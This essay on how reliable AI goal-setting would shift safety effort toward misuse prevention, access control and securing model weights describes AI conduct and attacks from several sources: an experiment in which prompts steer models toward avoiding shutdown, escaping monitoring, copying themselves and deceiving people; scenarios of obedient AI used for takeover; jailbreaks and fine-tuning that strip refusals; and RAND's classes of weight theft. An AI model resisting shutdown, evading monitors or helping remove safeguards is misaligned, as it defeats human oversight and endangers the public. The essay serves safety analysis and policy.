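# How reliable AI goal-setting would shift safety priorities toward access control and nonproliferation

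## What reliable goal-setting means and how it changes the sources of risk

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause serious harm in several ways, including by pursuing a goal its makers never meant to give it or by doing exactly what a person with harmful intentions asked. Much of the technical work in AI safety addresses the first problem by seeking a reliable way to give a system the goal its makers choose. If that work succeeded, unintended goals would cause less harm, but people could still use AI to do harm deliberately. Governments and companies would then have reason to reconsider how they divide their effort between improving training methods and controlling who can get capable systems, such as by guarding models against theft or controlling chip sales.

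All of this depends on AI goal-setting becoming reliable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable systems safe as a research agenda with many open problems.

### The terms

Reliable goal-setting is the ability to make an AI system pursue the goal its developer or operator chose, in new situations as well as in tests. Suppose a hospital tells a system to keep its drug stock above a safe minimum at the lowest lawful cost. With reliable goal-setting, the system does this during the trial month and still does it a year later, when a supplier has gone bankrupt and falsifying the ledger would be the cheapest way to satisfy an inspector. Saying that developers have this ability is a much stronger claim than the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes that thesis as claiming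 only that the possible AI designs include systems with very different goals, which can be true even if no engineer knows how to build them.

Alignment has a narrow and a wide meaning. In the narrow sense, which *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) adopts as a first approximation, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, even if what they want is harmful. Andy Matuschak's note *Aligned AI still poses terrible risk* (2023) gives the example of an AI perfectly aligned with a terrorist's values, which could still produce a horrific bioweapon. Other writers use the wide sense, in which only systems with good values are aligned, and would call the terrorist's system misaligned. The narrow sense matters here because it separates the engineering achievement from the question of whose goals the system serves.

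Here, an accident is harm from a system pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it. For example, a trading firm might train a system to raise profits and end up with one that tries to raise reported profits instead, and falsifies the accounts to do so. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses the word more broadly, for any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways. Its typical case is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Reliable goal-setting would do little to prevent that crash, because the car already had the right goal. Shah and colleagues make the needed distinction between misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake, where it does not know that harm will follow. An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake, for example, when it overloads a line that it does not know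 needs maintenance.

Misuse is harm caused by an AI system following the instructions of someone with a harmful aim. For example, a hacker who has an AI system attack a city's water supply is misusing it. Google DeepMind's definition is narrower and covers only users who act against the developer's intent. That suits a developer writing its own safety plan, but it leaves out cases where the developer, or someone senior inside the company, has the harmful aim.

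A holder is a person or organisation that can set a system's goals without being restricted by another party's safeguards. The company that trained a model is a holder, and so is a thief with a working copy. A subscriber who uses the model through the company's website usually is not, because the company can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close the account. But a subscriber who finds a way around those safeguards is a holder for as long as it works.

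A holder of an advanced model needs both its weights and enough compute to use them. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they can be copied like any other very large file. Compute is the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. Someone with both can run and alter the model, but someone who stole the weights of a very large model and owned only a laptop could make little use of them.

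An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used Qwen3, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, to study how far short instructions shift a model's behaviour. He distinguishes authorised steerability, which is how reliably the builder can get the behaviour he intends, from unauthorised steerability, which is how reliably an attacker can get behaviour the builder has ruled out. Open-weight models have similar levels of both, because anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals of dangerous requests. Hoscilowicz holds that keeping the weights private and selling access through the provider's own interface is currently the only widely deployed way to keep authorised steerability high while reducing unauthorised steerability.

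### The conditional claim

If developers can set goals reliably, few AI systems will pursue a goal that nobody chose, and accidents will become rare. Human intentions will stay the same, so a few of the people able to set a goal will still choose a harmful one, and their systems will now carry it out. A larger share of the remaining danger will therefore depend on how many people can set goals and who they are.

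Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also reasons in this order. In January 2026 he wrote that once we can be sure AI systems will not turn on humanity, attention has to move to misuse by humans, and that he fears biological weapons most, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) gives a fuller version of this argument. Herd expects the first very capable systems to follow their owners' orders, partly because the people in charge of such projects like power and partly because obedience looks easier to build than good values. He doubts that the first group to succeed will use its lead to stop everyone else, because trying would be risky and might start a war. He therefore expects the number of groups holding such systems to rise until one of them orders its system to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks humanity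 could survive with a handful of these systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. Unlike the simple claim, his argument also assumes that whoever attacks first probably wins. A commenter on the essay objected that if a first strike works that well, an early move to stop the spread should work too. Herd replied that such a move could succeed and still be difficult and bloody, and that the worst holder might be the one to make it.

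### The calculation

The claim specifies the direction of the change but not its size. A small calculation can illustrate possible sizes, using hypothetical values because nobody has measured any of these quantities.

Let r be the chance that a holder's system pursues the goal the holder set. Let a be the yearly chance that an off-target system causes a catastrophe, m the share of holders who would choose a catastrophic goal, and s the yearly chance that such a holder succeeds if the system does as told. For each holder, then:

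- yearly accident risk = (1 − r) × a
- yearly misuse risk = r × m × s

If a would-be dictator's AI system pursues a goal other than the one he intended, the formula counts the result as an accident. This makes sense because what he wanted no longer affects the outcome.

With a = 0.05, m = 0.001 and s = 0.05, one holder in a thousand is malicious, and an off-target system is as dangerous in a year as an obedient system with a malicious holder. The last two columns of the table give the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year with 10,000 holders.

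| r | Accident, per holder | Misuse, per holder | Accident, 10,000 holders | Misuse, 10,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.0045% | nearly 100% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 99% | 39% |
| 0.999 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 5% | 39% |

At r = 0.9, accident risk exceeds misuse risk by about 111 to 1. The two risks are equal near r = 0.999, when about one system in a thousand is off target, and by r = 0.9999 misuse risk is 10 times accident risk. The crossover falls there because one off-target system carries as much yearly risk as a thousand holders whose systems obey.

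The general crossing point is r = a / (a + m × s), which depends heavily on the inputs. If one holder in a hundred were malicious, misuse would overtake accident at about r = 0.99. If only one in a million were, r would have to reach 0.999999. Whether developers are now reliable enough for misuse to be the larger worry therefore depends on m and s as well as r, and m and s concern people, whom engineers have no special knowledge about.

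*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) presents a similar calculation. It models how long a civilisation lasts if E independent parties each hold the means to end it and each causes its end with probability P a year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y, and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (E × P). P covers every cause, intended or not, so it corresponds to the accident and misuse terms added together. With the illustrative values for r = 0.9999, the formula gives a median of about 1,260 years for 10 holders and about 15 months for 10,000.

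In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) applied the method to 3,000 molecular biologists, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. The median time until civilisation ended was 231 years, and with 30,000 biologists it fell to 23. Adding a hostile machine with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation was equivalent to adding 50,000 biologists. Sotos concluded that the people deserve attention before the machine. This follows only if there are many such people and few hostile machines. If every holder runs a capable system and a tenth of those systems have goals other than the intended ones, the same arithmetic favours giving priority to the machines.

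Sotos put the number of holders, E, at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a future biological technique, he used the number of people who regularly publish on genetic methods as a proxy, and found about 180,000 author names with five or more papers in eight years. He counts only parties with the "full stack", meaning they can both obtain and deliver the weapon, and he notes that good defences reduce the count. Having a capable AI model likewise falls well short of being able to cause a catastrophe with it, and the two-term calculation includes that gap in s.

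### A relative shift and an absolute one

As r increases from 0.9 to 0.9999 in the table, misuse risk per holder rises by only about 11%, in proportion to r, while accident risk falls a thousandfold. Total risk drops by a factor of about 92, and misuse grows from under 1% of it to about 91%. On these assumptions, misuse becomes the main danger because accident risk has fallen so far, and the world is much safer overall.

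At r = 0.9999, the yearly misuse risk is about 0.05% with 10 holders and 39% with 10,000, which is a strong argument for keeping the number small. Accident risk also grows with the number of holders, and restricting access lowers the combined risk by more percentage points while goal-setting is still unreliable. Going from 10,000 holders to 10 lowers the combined yearly risk from near certainty to about 5% at r = 0.9, and from 42% to 0.055% at r = 0.9999. Greater reliability does, however, reduce the share of the risk that better alignment methods can remove. At r = 0.9, they could remove most of the danger. At r = 0.9999 with 10,000 holders, another tenfold improvement in alignment lowers accident risk from 5% to 0.5% but leaves misuse risk at 39%.

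An absolute shift, in which misuse risk itself climbs steeply, requires s to depend on reliability, which it plausibly does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that nobody can carry out a deliberate plan through a system that does not dependably act on their goals, and most catastrophic plans are long. If a plan has 50 steps and the system stays on task through each with probability 90%, the whole plan succeeds 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about 0.5%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. Using those two success rates for s, together with the change in r from 0.9 to 0.9999, raises misuse risk per holder roughly two hundredfold. With 10 holders, misuse risk goes from about 0.005% a year to nearly 1%. Even so, the combined risk per holder falls about fivefold, because the accidents avoided outweigh the misuse added. With a small enough a or a large enough m, the combined risk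 would rise.

The jump from 0.5% to 95% is close to the largest effect that better reliability could have, and real plans would probably show less. Those figures assume that one failed step ruins the whole plan. If the malicious holder notices each failure and can retry the step once, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and the plan already succeeds about 60% of the time before any improvement in reliability. Steps also fail for reasons unrelated to the system's goal, such as when the model lacks the skill, a supplier refuses an order, or a culture dies in the laboratory. Better goal-setting would not prevent those failures. The effect should be largest for long plans that an AI system runs alone, with little chance to check or repeat a step, and smallest for plans in which a competent person supervises and the hard part is physical.

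### What the numbers assume

The most doubtful assumption is independence. The table treats each holder's system as a separate draw, but holders often run copies of the same model, and one flaw in training would put all the copies off target together. Suppose 10,000 holders share a single model with r = 0.9. There is a 10% chance that every copy is off target, which makes a catastrophe practically certain, and a 90% chance that none is. Accident risk is then 10% instead of nearly 100%, while misuse risk stays at about 35%. Misuse is therefore the larger danger at a level of reliability where the table shows accident risk as much higher. Limiting the number of holders also helps less, because with a shared flaw accident risk can't exceed 1 − r however many copies are running. Human motives don't come from a shared training run, although a war or a political movement could turn many holders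 toward misuse at once.

The value of m is also unlikely to stay constant as the number of holders grows. In Herd's scenario, a holder may strike because he fears that another will, and each new holder gives the rest more to fear, so misuse would grow faster than the number of holders. The risk also depends on whether malice is a lasting trait or a choice each holder makes every year. If it is a trait, 10 holders have about a 1% chance of including a malicious one, and misuse risk never exceeds that, however much time passes. If it is a yearly choice, the risk over a century is nearly 5%.

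The formula leaves out some dangers, including mistakes and structural risk. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to be much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing works well when no adversary is involved. Structural risk is harder to set aside. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the term for harm that arises from the incentives a technology creates. They compare it to the European railway timetables of 1914, which on one reading pushed governments towards rapid mobilisation and helped to widen a war that few of them wanted, even though the railways ran as intended and nobody misused them. David Krueger goes further in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), arguing that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural and that reckless and negligent deployment is a prominent part of it.

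Krueger's objection applies more to the labels than to the arithmetic, because negligence can enter the formula through r. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Holders could likewise skip a method of reliable goal-setting if it were slow or expensive, so r must reflect the methods they actually use. If 1% of 10,000 holders skipped the method and ran systems at r = 0.9 while everyone else ran theirs at 0.9999, yearly accident risk would rise from about 5% to about 42%, slightly more than the risk from misuse.

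## Whether better alignment makes misuse more dangerous

Alignment research may have a downside as well as a benefit, because long harmful plans need dependable systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this downside for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that outperforms humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity because power helps with almost any goal, and an aligned AGI might do the same for whoever gives it orders.

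The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that operators with a near-monopoly on completely aligned AGI could have more power than any present technology gives, including nuclear weapons. He expects that somebody would eventually abuse this power even if the first operators were kind, because people change and successors take over. He also argues that the danger from misaligned AGI should fall close to zero once developers know how to align it and do so, while the danger from aligned AGI lasts as long as the systems exist. He would rather have liberal democracies build AGI as a public institution that has its own norms and that no single operator can command, somewhat like a constitutional court.

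Much of this argument depends on the word "eventually". Any constant yearly risk produces a catastrophe over a long enough period, but at 0.05% a year the chance takes about 1,400 years to reach one half. Friederich's reasoning gives reason to worry about obedient systems in general, but it does not show how soon a catastrophe would happen.

### Whose goals the system serves

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that the meaning of the word "alignment" can settle the question. A system is always aligned with some person or group, which they call the alignment target, such as its designers, its users or all of humanity. If the target is the board of one company, the system gives no weight to anyone else's interests, and nothing in its goals limits how badly it may treat outsiders when that suits the board. If the target instead includes every moral patient, meaning every being whose interests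 matter morally in their own right, there is nobody outside it for the system to disregard, so alignment no longer implies misuse by definition.

This argument is valid, but it offers limited comfort. A system with such a wide target would have to weigh the claims of all the target's members together, because a system that obeyed each member in turn would let any of them harm the rest. Somebody must also choose the wide target, and a would-be dictator who can set goals reliably will choose himself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that many people can retrain a system after its makers have aligned it, so even members of the original target are exposed to misuse. They conclude that the size of the tradeoff is an empirical question.

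Alignment also comes in degrees. With luck, a partly aligned system would never try to seize power and would also be too erratic to carry out a long criminal plan. But a very powerful system that follows orders only some of the time could carry out a single catastrophic order and still be as dangerous on its own as before.

Systems also differ in whether they stay aligned when people change their minds. A system is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's goals now, whether or not they will match later. It is dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching as the group's goals change, for instance because its underlying goal is to do whatever the group wants at the time. Imagine that a health ministry builds a system to allocate vaccines by medical need, and a later minister wants to withhold them from a rebellious province. A dynamically aligned system would follow the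 new minister, while a statically aligned one would keep allocating by need despite his orders. But the statically aligned system would also ignore a well-meant correction if the original rules turned out to neglect a disease.

Static alignment thus carries more risk of misalignment, and dynamic alignment more risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current training produces. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions looks dynamic, while training it on a fixed body of human preferences looks static. Commercial demand probably favours dynamic alignment, since few customers want an assistant they cannot redirect. Some safety research also favours it, because a corrigible system, one that accepts outside correction, is easier to repair. Such a system is also easier to repurpose.

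### What access each technique needs

The number of people who can misuse an alignment technique depends on the access it requires. Prompting requires the least, since anyone who can send text to a model can attempt a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung foresaw no general defence against jailbreaks, because so many different prompts are possible.

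Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, requires the model's weights or a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service. The best-known method of making chatbots behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a form of fine-tuning. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answers they prefer, and the second model's scores guide the chatbot's training. In a variant called constitutional AI, an AI system supplies the feedback instead of people. Developers normally use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but they would work for other aims. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that it makes pernicious systems easier to train, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out. A small amount of further fine-tuning can also undo a model's harmlessness.

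In representation engineering, an engineer finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a trait such as honesty, then inserts that pattern to change what the model does. The same procedure can make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's internal activations. Anyone with suitable hardware has that access to an open-weight model, but only the developer or a thief with a copy of the weights has it for a closed one.

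Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung believe that training for helpfulness and honesty raises the risk of misuse even by ordinary users, because a model without it would be too poor an assistant to be very dangerous. Harmlessness training lowers the risk. They had little evidence about biological weapons, the misuse that people fear most. Two studies from 2024 compared attack plans made using only the internet with plans made using a language model as well, and neither found a significant difference in how workable the plans were. The signs they cite that models do help come from developers' own reports on their 2025 models.

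Better alignment could well reduce misuse by ordinary users, though, because refusals are a product of alignment too. If a developer could reliably give a model the goal of never helping to make a pathogen, a subscriber could not get that help with a clever prompt. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on how responses to AI risks differ, says alignment might help against misuse, provided the most capable models have safeguards that nobody can remove. A thief who can retrain the model can choose what it refuses, and better alignment techniques would help him do so. Better alignment would therefore probably reduce misuse by people who need the developer's permission to use a model and increase it among those who hold the model themselves.

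Even someone who stole a very capable agent might struggle to redirect it if it had a fixed goal of resisting misuse. Researchers usually consider such goal stability dangerous because it also obstructs people trying to correct a faulty system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest studying whether goal stability can hinder misuse without greatly increasing the risk of AI takeover. They are more hopeful about robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under strange or hostile inputs. Robustness stabilises whatever goals the system has without giving anyone a new way to change them, although a perfectly robust system with a badly chosen goal would be very hard to correct. They also propose a programme of "worst-case AI safety" that would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over what systems do.

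They call their conclusions speculative, and they looked at only a few techniques in a field that changes quickly. They also do not recommend giving up on alignment. A method that increases misuse risk can still be worth using if it reduces takeover risk by more.

### How far a short instruction moves a model

Hoscilowicz provides a small piece of experimental evidence. He used 76 written scenarios, each giving a model a chance to avoid shutdown, escape monitoring, copy itself, deceive people or take extra computer privileges. He ran each scenario with two endings to the prompt. In one, he told the model to put uninterrupted completion of its task first and to keep control of the resources it needed. In the other, he told it to be transparent and comply with human overrides, and forbade deception, copying and resistance to shutdown. Another model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether each answer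 proposed or endorsed the power-preserving behaviour.

He tested three versions of Qwen3 in two sizes, about 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The Base version was not trained to follow instructions, the Instruct version was, and the Thinking version had further training for long reasoning. The table gives the share of answers that showed power-preserving behaviour.

| Model | Encouraging ending | Restraining ending | Gap in percentage points |
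|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

The larger Instruct model went from 81.69% to 2.82% with a short change in wording. The comparison with the Base models is more relevant to the tradeoff. Models trained to follow instructions obeyed the restraining ending far better than the Base models did, but they also showed 6 to 22 points more power-preserving behaviour under the encouraging one. We would expect this pattern if training for obedience helps whoever writes the instruction.

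The numbers are small, however. The figures for the larger Instruct model match 58 and 2 answers out of 71, so a few of the 76 scenarios seem to be missing from the count. Hoscilowicz also excluded some unusable answers from the Base models, which makes the comparison with them uneven. He reports that the larger Instruct model behaved better than the smaller one under the restraining ending, but the difference was 2 answers against 3. He advises readers to ignore differences of a few points and look only at the large gaps.

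Those gaps show that the models are sensitive to instructions, but they don't establish that the models have goals that hold up in new situations. Each model wrote one answer to each prompt, immediately after reading what attitude to take, so the answers don't show how it would behave without that instruction. The automated judge assessed only text, and a model may describe a way of avoiding shutdown without being disposed to use it. Part of the improvement came from refusals. The larger Instruct model refused about 20% of the time under the restraining ending and about 13% under the encouraging one.

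The study is better evidence of unauthorised steerability, because a user can write the encouraging sentence as easily as a developer can write the restraining one. Hoscilowicz suggests that if open-weight models approach superhuman ability and stay this easy to steer, the main danger might be large-scale misuse by people rather than uncontrollable AI.

### Alignment as a selling point

Alignment work may also increase the danger by making AI products good enough to sell. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes this argument about artificial superintelligence, or systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task. His main example is RLHF. Earlier chatbots often gave offensive replies, but RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press to accept. ChatGPT's success then helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. *Notes on Existential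 Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) compares practical alignment methods with the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so these systems help make a nuclear arsenal possible.

Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers want products that follow instructions. No customer pays to keep dangerous technologies from becoming cheap and easy to make, so that kind of safety remains in short supply as AI advances. He also expects militaries, intelligence agencies and criminals to adapt alignment techniques to build systems with far fewer limits and often conflicting goals.

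Some readers took him to mean that developers should leave superintelligence unaligned. He answered with the example of a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms would help her, but pursuing arm strength for its own sake would eventually slow her down. He thinks control over AI is likewise a means to safety that people have mistaken for safety itself. He also rejects the suggestion that he worries about misuse instead of rogue systems. He worries about the destructive power the technology would give to whoever or whatever uses it.

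How strong the argument is depends on what would have happened without RLHF. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots presentable and might soon have found another method. The launch of ChatGPT is also a single case, and it is hard to separate the effect of the model's polite behaviour from that of its underlying ability. Wide adoption creates many holders only indirectly, by drawing more developers into the field, because most people who use a commercial chatbot work within its provider's safeguards. If adoption also brings powerful systems sooner, governments have less time to build defences.

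### From obedience to disaster

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd argues that the danger comes from order-following AI systems spreading until someone who controls one attacks. He adds that developers may favour obedient systems because obedience seems to let them correct errors as they go.

He uses the term "pivotal act" for a decisive early move to stop anyone else from building AGI. He assumes that AI improves fairly gradually, so the first group to succeed would have no miraculous weapon. It would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then watch the whole world for new ones. Company executives may not have the nerve to try this. A government would be more likely to try, but its attempt would carry a greater risk of nuclear war.

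If nobody makes the attempt, Herd expects the holders to face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody attacked. He thinks an attacker could build self-copying factories, if necessary underground or away from Earth, and keep growing stronger until it had a weapon that would work. The advantage of striking first favours the most vicious, and the result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

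After discussing the essay with its readers, Herd changed one step of the argument. The danger now seemed so plain to him that he expected the first groups to attempt a pivotal act after all, even a risky one. He hoped it would be a worldwide moratorium, which the groups' own AI systems would enforce with as little force as possible, along with a promise to share the benefits so that other governments would agree. The groups would then use their obedient systems to work out how to build an AI with good values. In a later draft comment on American AI policy, posted in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he hoped that governments would slow the spread of AGI, perhaps with the United States and China working together. If the first group acts early and succeeds, the danger depends on who that group is and what it does with its position, rather than on a growing number of AGI holders.

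In the best replies to the essay, commenters dispute the assumption that whoever strikes first wins. One accepted that attackers may have this advantage in biotechnology but doubted that they have it in every other field. If defenders can usually withstand an attack, each additional holder adds much less risk than Herd fears. Another suggested that preventing others from taking permanent control of the world might be far easier than taking it. A third thought that more participants could make the world safer, because everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor. But that deterrence requires knowing who the attacker is, and Herd's attacker stays hidden until it is ready.

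Another reply was that every holder would have a superhuman adviser. If the advisers could foresee that a fight for total victory would ruin everyone, they would say so and propose a way to cooperate. That might restrain holders who would attack only out of fear, but it would do little to stop one who wants to rule and thinks he would probably win.

Herd calls his scenario frighteningly likely but acknowledges good arguments that it is not inevitable. His conclusion depends on every step of the argument, and each step is a judgement about people and technologies that do not yet exist. The claim that striking first gives an advantage is the easiest step to study, because researchers can compare attack and defence in fields such as computer security or biology.

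### Whether misuse and misalignment need separate names

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which draws on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, on which this dispute depends. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something harmful on its own. What happens next will look much the same as if the system had decided to do it without being told.

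Ngo finds the same overlap in technical work. A company can use much of the same equipment to monitor its AI systems for bad behaviour and to monitor its customers. Detecting a system that seems well behaved until some circumstance changes its behaviour is much like detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to cause such a change. Jailbreaking resembles AI systems passing each other secret messages, since in both cases an input leads a system to do something bad.

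Ngo thinks it matters more to governments who is involved. People discussing AI and biological weapons usually have terrorists in mind, and the threat from terrorists is a reason to restrict open release. But states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have capable AI whatever the rules on open release. If states are the main concern, wider release might even help with defence. Who is involved matters for misalignment too, because a misaligned system on one obscure server is a different problem from one that a major military uses throughout its forces. Ngo therefore suggests speaking of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. He says that for most purposes nobody needs to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

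Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list policies that should lower the risks of both takeover and misuse, such as slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess models before release, making developers liable for harm, and requiring sellers of compute to know their customers. They see no clear reason why a measure that works well against one risk would make the other worse. More public funding for alignment research, however, may reduce the risk of takeover while increasing the risk of misuse. Open release is harder to classify. It gives more people the chance to misuse a model and makes safe deployment harder to ensure, but it also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power.

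The distinction is useful again when someone has to respond to an alarm. Suppose a monitor catches an AI agent designing a pathogen. If the agent did this against its instructions, the user may have done nothing wrong, every copy of the model is suspect, and the developer needs to stop them all and find the fault in the training. If the user asked for the pathogen, the model may have obeyed just as it was trained to, and more obedience training would not help. The developer should close the account and call the police, who will want to know whether the user can get a similar model elsewhere. Monitoring also works only if whoever runs it is trustworthy. A developer can use it to catch a disobedient system or a criminal customer, but it offers no protection if the developer's own management gave the order.

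*Alignment is not all you need* divides the work along similar lines. It recommends countering most misuse with existing measures, such as those that stop bioterrorists today, and with better protection for critical infrastructure. It treats misalignment as a technical problem that researchers have worked on for years and still don't know how to solve.

Ngo's proposal is most useful while nobody can tell whether the people or the machines in a coalition are deciding what it does. Reliable goal-setting would remove much of that uncertainty, because the systems would be pursuing goals that people had given them. Investigators would still need to find out which people. Governments would also have more ways to intervene. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that social arrangements can do little to contain a sufficiently powerful system once it is loose and has the goal of disempowering humanity.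 Misuse depends much more on such arrangements, including how many people have access to AGI, what other resources they have and how closely anyone monitors their use of it.

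## Protecting model weights from theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model for a small fraction of what the developer spent. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. To run a stolen model, a thief also needs compute and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

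Reliable goal-setting would make a stolen model more useful to a criminal group, which could give it a long plan and leave it to work. With an erratic model, the group would need the skill to watch it closely and redo the steps it got wrong. The developer's safeguards probably wouldn't delay the group for long, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, whether the model was stolen or openly released. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance on open-weight models, warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections without making it worse at its tasks.

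A thief may also need the goal-setting method, especially if changing the model's goals requires retraining it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal this kind of know-how. It is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. Developers also have a good reason to share alignment methods, because a competitor without them is more likely to cause an accident. The weights are easier to guard because the files are very large and few people need to read them directly.

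Thieves are probably more dangerous than the average holder, because they have already shown that they will break the law to get a powerful system. The calculation in the first section assumed that one holder in a thousand would choose a catastrophic goal. If one thief in twenty would do so, each thief a security team keeps out would have carried 50 times as much misuse risk as an ordinary holder. Both figures are hypothetical, and many thieves would only want to sell the model or catch up with a competitor.

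Weight security also prevents accidents, because some of the people it keeps out would be careless. Someone who takes a leaked model to save money may retrain it badly, skip the developer's tests and leave it running unwatched. In the first section's example, the yearly accident risk among 10,000 holders rose from about 5% to about 42% when 100 of them skipped the goal-setting method. Keeping careless people out therefore matters most while good goal-setting is difficult or expensive, and less once it is easy enough for everyone to use.

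### RAND's five levels

The RAND team, led by Sella Nevo, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
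|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with security rules that apply to every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
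| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The 38 methods fall into nine classes. Attackers can run malicious code on the company's machines, steal or guess logins, break the system that checks logins, or bypass that system by finding a less protected copy of the weights. They can use attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. They can also eavesdrop on equipment or reach networks that have no internet connection, enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products, or bribe and blackmail staff. Strong defences against one class do not make up for weak defences against another, because a thief who can bribe an engineer does not need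 to break the encryption. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for states and similarly capable attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals may not defend against them. States can also spread the cost of developing a method over many targets, so each additional attack costs them little.

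RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the security level needed against the strongest attackers. It expected that developing and installing the necessary measures might take years, giving five as an example, and it doubted that companies would do the work unprompted. But it thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These included cutting the number of people with access to the weights, keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and hiring outsiders to try to steal the weights.

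The lower levels have better support than the upper ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed only over details of SL3. For the upper levels, some thought SL3 would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct a top state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must authorise no more than a few dozen people to access the weights. Public records can't settle these arguments. RAND knew of one definite leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, but many of its national security experts said that victims and governments never disclose the vast majority of the strongest state attacks, so a short list of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe.

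Other researchers have since tried to turn the top level into something a company could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, is meant to be an updateable standard for AI data centres that also protects researchers' productivity. It gives builders and inspectors a common target, which is useful because parts of SL5 affect how a data centre is built, but it does not show that any company has reached that target.

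### A limit on outgoing data

RAND advises companies to start work on physically limiting how much data can leave the networks that hold their model weights. Such limits would slow theft because the files are so large. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up about 1,050 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in 14 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but would need 105 days if the hardware let out only 10 gigabytes a day.

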